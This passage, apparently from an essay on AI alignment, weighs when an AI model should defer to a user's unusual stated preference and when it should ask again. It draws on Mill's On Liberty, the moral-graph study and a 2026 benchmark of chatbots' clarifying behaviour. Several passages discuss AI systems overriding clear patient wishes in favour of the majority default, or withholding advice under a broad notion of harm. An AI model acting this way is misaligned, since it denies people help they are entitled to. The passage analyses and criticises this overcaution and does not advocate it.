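The default also matters after someone states an unusual preference, because the statement may be a mistake. Suppose the default is right for 95% of patients, but a tired patient who is hard of hearing answers questions correctly only 95% of the time. If she says she wants to stay alert, she is as likely to be a typical patient who misheard the question as one who really wants to stay alert.

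Asking only once is therefore worthless, because neither answer gives the AI a reason to depart from the default. But the AI can ask again whenever the first answer is surprising, and depart from the default only if she repeats it. If her errors are independent, this plan has a total expected loss of about 0.69, including 0.55 from asking the questions, compared with 1.0 for acting at once. The methods of Dong and colleagues and of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues look only one question ahead, so they could miss the benefit of the second question in a case like this.

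An exception may also be sincere but temporary. A patient in a panic may refuse everything, and a patient with delirium may hold a view in the evening that she would have rejected that morning. Asking again a minute later won't help in either case, because the panic or delirium will still be there.

An unusual request may also come from an impostor. Suppose one account holder in 10,000 really wants to give all their savings to a stranger, and fraudsters make the same request through one account in 1,000. About 91% of these requests are then fraudulent. The rarer the real want, the more likely a request for it comes from an impostor, at least when an impostor has something to gain.

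Common preferences often protect people from others. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* points out that people adapt their preferences to what is available to them, including in oppressive or addictive environments. If a patient says in front of her husband that she wants no visitors, the fact that most patients like visitors is a good reason to ask her again after he leaves.

These are strong reasons to check an unusual request, but weaker reasons to override it. They also call for different checks. *What Don't I Know About User's Preferences?* (2026) argues that an assistant should base its response on why it is uncertain as well as how uncertain it is. It could ask, suggest something without doing it, keep observing, choose a reversible alternative or stay silent. The AI can ask again in case it misheard, or wait in case the person is in a temporary state. Neither will stop an impostor,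 who can confirm the request the next day, so the AI would have to reach the person some other way.

### Boots that fit

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill made the classic case for leaving unusual people alone. He argued that when society overrules someone about their own affairs, it relies on "general presumptions". These may be wrong, and even correct ones "are as likely as not to be misapplied to individual cases" by people who see those cases only from outside. Mill doubted that it is easier to fit a man with a life than with boots, which have to be made to his measure or chosen from a whole warehouse.

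Mill's "as likely as not" is an exaggeration if the presumption is true of 95% of people and nothing else is known about the person. But Mill was objecting to interference with people who had already made up their minds. If a patient says clearly that she wants to stay alert, and such statements are 99.9% reliable, the probability that she means it is about 98%, even though only 5% of patients want this. An AI that still follows the majority can't justify doing so as good prediction, so it needs some other reason to overrule her.

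Mill accepted that others may offer a person even unwelcome advice, as long as that person remains the final judge. The principle covers only adults with ordinary understanding and matters that affect nobody else against their will, so it gives little guidance about a patient with delirium. It also leaves open how an AI should guess what someone wants when they have said nothing.

Checking also burdens some people more than others, which an average doesn't show. In the plan with a second question, the AI asks again for 95% of the patients who want to stay alert but for only 5% of the others. The same people will often meet such checks elsewhere, because unusual preferences tend to go together. Suppose an unconventional person has six unusual preferences and a conventional person has one, and each has to defend them to five organisations. The unconventional person faces 30 challenges and the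 conventional person five. If each challenge has a 5% chance of making someone give way, 79% of unconventional people will give way at least once, compared with 23% of conventional people.

Much of this burden is avoidable. A patient could record a wish once, confirm it under good conditions, and have every system accept the record, much as Georgette Malette tried to do with the card in her purse. The record would have to be easy to change, or systems would keep following it by default after the patient's wishes had changed.

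The other loss is harder to quantify. Mill argued that somebody had to be the first to follow each good custom. He thought few experiments in living would improve on established practice, but society can't tell which ones will until people try them. A learner that predicts wants from past behaviour has no examples of a way of life that nobody has tried. If it steers the first person back towards the default, everyone who might later have copied that person also loses. The ask-or-act rule leaves this out, because L covers only the harm to the person the AI is serving.

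Some evidence suggests that AI can make people more alike. Gârbacea cites a study in which prolonged use of language models led to a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral on contested questions. Writing a more neutral essay is very different from giving up an unusual life, though, so the study only weakly supports Mill's worry.

### Whose exceptions count?

Published proposals for aligning AI differ on how far an AI should follow the common preference. Gârbacea argues for bounded personalisation, in which a language model learns each person's preferences within limits. Tone, level of detail and other matters that mainly affect the user can vary freely. Sensitive topics and vulnerable users require safeguards, such as letting people see, correct and delete what the model has inferred about them. Factual accuracy and protection from harm should stay the same for everyone. If it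 is unclear what someone wants, the model should behave conservatively and can ask.

Gârbacea takes several objections to personalisation seriously. Models that behave differently for each user are harder to audit, and a system that knows someone's weaknesses could exploit them. A system that satisfies current preferences too well could also remove the friction that leads people to reconsider those preferences. Gârbacea replies that forcing everyone to conform to the majority is a form of manipulation too. That seems fair, but outsiders can more easily detect a general push towards the average than a push designed for one person.

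*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that an AI should aim to meet the standards that suit its social role, not to satisfy preferences, whether one person's or everyone's. The people it affects should negotiate those standards. On this view, a good assistant does not presume to know what someone wants. If a choice is hard, it helps the person make an informed decision without claiming to know which option is best. It gives weight to the values behind a request, which can take priority over the request itself, and it may refuse to harm others. Preferences still matter as evidence of what people value.

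In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) propose a way to collect such standards from the public. They recruited 500 people, representative of the United States in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions a user might ask a chatbot, such as a Christian girl's request for advice about an abortion. A chatbot then interviewed them about what they would pay attention to when answering, and summarised what they said as a value.

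Next, participants read short stories about someone who moved from one value to another, and judged whether that person had become wiser. If a majority thought so, the researchers added a link from the first value to the second for that kind of situation. They call the resulting network, with 85 values and 100 links, a moral graph. They used PageRank, a method for ranking web pages, to find the best values for a situation. It gives a value more credit for beating other highly ranked values.

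Afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought that their own value had ended up in a fair position. This is a good result for such divisive topics, but these figures can't show whether the remaining 11% or so were the people with the most unusual values. GPT-4 wrote the stories, with instructions to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so it may have influenced the judgements.

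The moral graph can raise a minority's view above its share of the vote. In 60 conversations, a participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The most common value in these conversations, "Informed Autonomy", appeared in 22%, or about 13 of them. As more people took part, this value rose to the top of the PageRank ranking but fell slightly in the ranking by direct votes. This is encouraging, but it is only one value on one topic, and about 13 people shared it, so it was not a lone exception.

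The table applies each proposal to two patients whose cases show where the proposals differ. One prefers a clear head to relief from pain, a choice that mainly affects her. The other wants the light on all night in a shared room so that she can write letters.

| Proposal | The patient who wants a clear head | The patient who wants the light on |
|---|---|---|
| Gârbacea | Adapt to her, with safeguards because she is vulnerable | Hold her to the same limits as everyone else |
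| *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* | Help her to make an informed choice and respect it | Follow a rule that neither she nor her roommate could reasonably reject |
| Klingefjord and colleagues | Apply the value that the public judged wisest for such patients | Look for a value that balances both interests, and otherwise vote or use separate models |

Whether Gârbacea's proposal protects the first patient depends on who decides what counts as harm. Its list of things that must not vary includes content that could harm the user, and a cautious developer might decide that this covers advice on managing without morphine.

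Under the moral graph, a majority decides how the AI should treat her choice, but not necessarily what she should choose. One value from the trial was to encourage the person to decide without imposing any other agenda, which would protect her completely. Another was to help the person find people in their life with more wisdom and experience. An AI following this value might send her to relatives who all think she should take the morphine.

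For the patient who wants the light on, the effect on her roommate matters much more than how rare her wish is. Mill would agree that others have a say once someone's conduct harms their interests, though the harm alone doesn't settle whether to interfere. The common preference helps the AI guess what the roommate wants, which is probably to sleep in the dark. But the AI can also ask the roommate, and may find that a small reading lamp bothers nobody.

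Klingefjord and colleagues expect that some conflicts are really about power and have no balancing value. Their trial left about 4% of conflicts unresolved, which gives the model discretion. Separate models are a reasonable solution when two people can act independently. They don't help two people who share a light switch, and a vote would again favour the common preference.

### Do chatbots ask when they should?

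Dey, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested whether language models change their approach as a user's preference becomes less certain. In one example, a user says she likes savoury food, later mentions exploring local bakeries, and finally says she has come to enjoy something sweet. Her preference for savoury food is settled at first, then uncertain, then revised. An assistant can act on the stored preference, ask for more information, confirm that the preference still holds, hedge by offering several options, or change course.

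For each of 500 dialogues in five languages, the researchers first had three people choose the best reply. They then tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, on about 25,000 turns of simulated conversation. A reply counted as acceptable if its main strategy was one that people tended to prefer in that situation.

| | Settled | Uncertain | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's choices that favoured exploiting the stored preference | 90.4% | 8.5% | 6.2% |
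| Models' replies that mainly exploited it | 83% | 59% | 52% |
| Acceptable replies when models wrote their own | 83.1% | 36.9% | 47.9% |
| Acceptable replies when models picked from four options | 90.3% | 82.4% | 83.5% |

The models could usually recognise a good reply, in a test where random picking would have scored 50%, but they often failed to write one. They mainly had trouble choosing a strategy. When told which strategy to use, they carried it out on 95% of turns.

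Prompting with instructions, worked examples or step-by-step reasoning didn't fix this. It tended to make the models more cautious everywhere, so they did better when preferences were uncertain but worse when preferences were settled. Training worked better: in four smaller models, ordinary reinforcement learning raised the share of acceptable replies from 48.0% to 55.5%. Adding a reward for matching the model's internal representation of its strategy to the mix of strategies that people preferred raised the share to 65.5%.

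The scoring probably makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. Dey and colleagues classified each reply by its dominant strategy, and many replies that exploited the stored preference also contained a question or a hedge. If a chatbot suggests a savoury snack and asks whether the user would like something sweet instead, a wrong guess does almost no harm, and the ask-or-act rule might well favour that reply. The study measured which replies people liked but didn't vary how much harm a wrong guess would do.

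The models also relied too much on what the user had said before, which is different from relying on what most people want. This could even help someone with an unusual but steady preference, because the stored preference would be the unusual one. Dey and colleagues didn't test whether models are equally unlikely to check a guess based on what most people want. If they are, a patient who has never mentioned her wishes would have to raise them with the chatbot herself.
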